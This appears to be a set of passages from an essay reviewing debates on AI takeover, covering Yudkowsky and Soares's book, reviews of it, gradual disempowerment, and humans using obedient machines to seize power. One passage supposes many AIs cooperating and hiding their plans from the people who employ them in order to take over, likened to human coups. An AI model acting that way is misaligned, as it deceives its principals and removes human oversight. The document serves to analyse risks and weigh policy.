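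This is the right standard, and it rules out any argument that moves directly from imperfect prediction to safety. But it doesn't settle whether the AI starts from a position in which it could win. A review in Lawfare describes a hypothetical conflict between a superintelligence and all 8.3 billion people alive today, who begin with nearly all the land, factories and weapons, and might have other AIs on their side. The reviewer in Understanding AI thinks the relevant comparison is between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best AI, which he expects to be only a few months behind. His argument holds only if people can trust the second-best AI and a few months is too short for the best one to win.

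If the ceilings are low, the quick takeover has to rely on technology that works almost as soon as the AI has designed it, or on control of computers that people can't do without. Yudkowsky and Soares's case would then depend mainly on their claims about engineering and biology, and it could still hold even if they were wrong about elections and financial markets.

Many AIs acting together would need less intelligence to take over than a lone AI would. If companies and governments had filled their offices, factories and armies with AI, the AIs would already have the resources that a lone AI lacks. They would still have to cooperate and hide their plans from the people who employed them. Tight limits on what intelligence can achieve would make a takeover harder to plan, but human-level AIs could perhaps manage it, since human officers have carried out many successful coups.

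People could also use AI to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists this among the challenges that advanced AI would create, along with new weapons such as swarms of drones. *Liberty by Design* explains how automation could make seizing power easier. Most soldiers would refuse an order to fire on civilians, and governments and companies cannot function if their workers leave, but a leader with obedient machines would not face these obstacles. The machines could be no smarter than ordinary soldiers and clerks, so a low ceiling on intelligence would offer almost no protection against this.

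People could gradually lose control without any AI planning a takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI replaced enough workers, officials and advisers, institutions would have less reason to consider what people wanted. This could happen without anyone predicting it, just as New Zealand's first settlers didn't have to predict the moa's extinction to cause it.

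To gain great power, AI needs only to be about as good as people and cheaper. If people are already close to the best possible performance at most jobs, they can't stay ahead by improving. The main exception is leadership. If AI is no better than people at long-term strategy, as Barak and Edelman expect, a firm or country loses little by keeping humans in charge, and people have a better chance of keeping the final say.

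*More Was Possible*, Asterisk's critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that these differences matter for policy. Yudkowsky and Soares propose strict worldwide monitoring of computer chips, which makes most sense if a single AI could win within weeks. Someone who thinks limits on what AI can achieve rule this out has more reason to worry about who commands automated armies and which decisions people hand over to machines simply because machines are cheaper.
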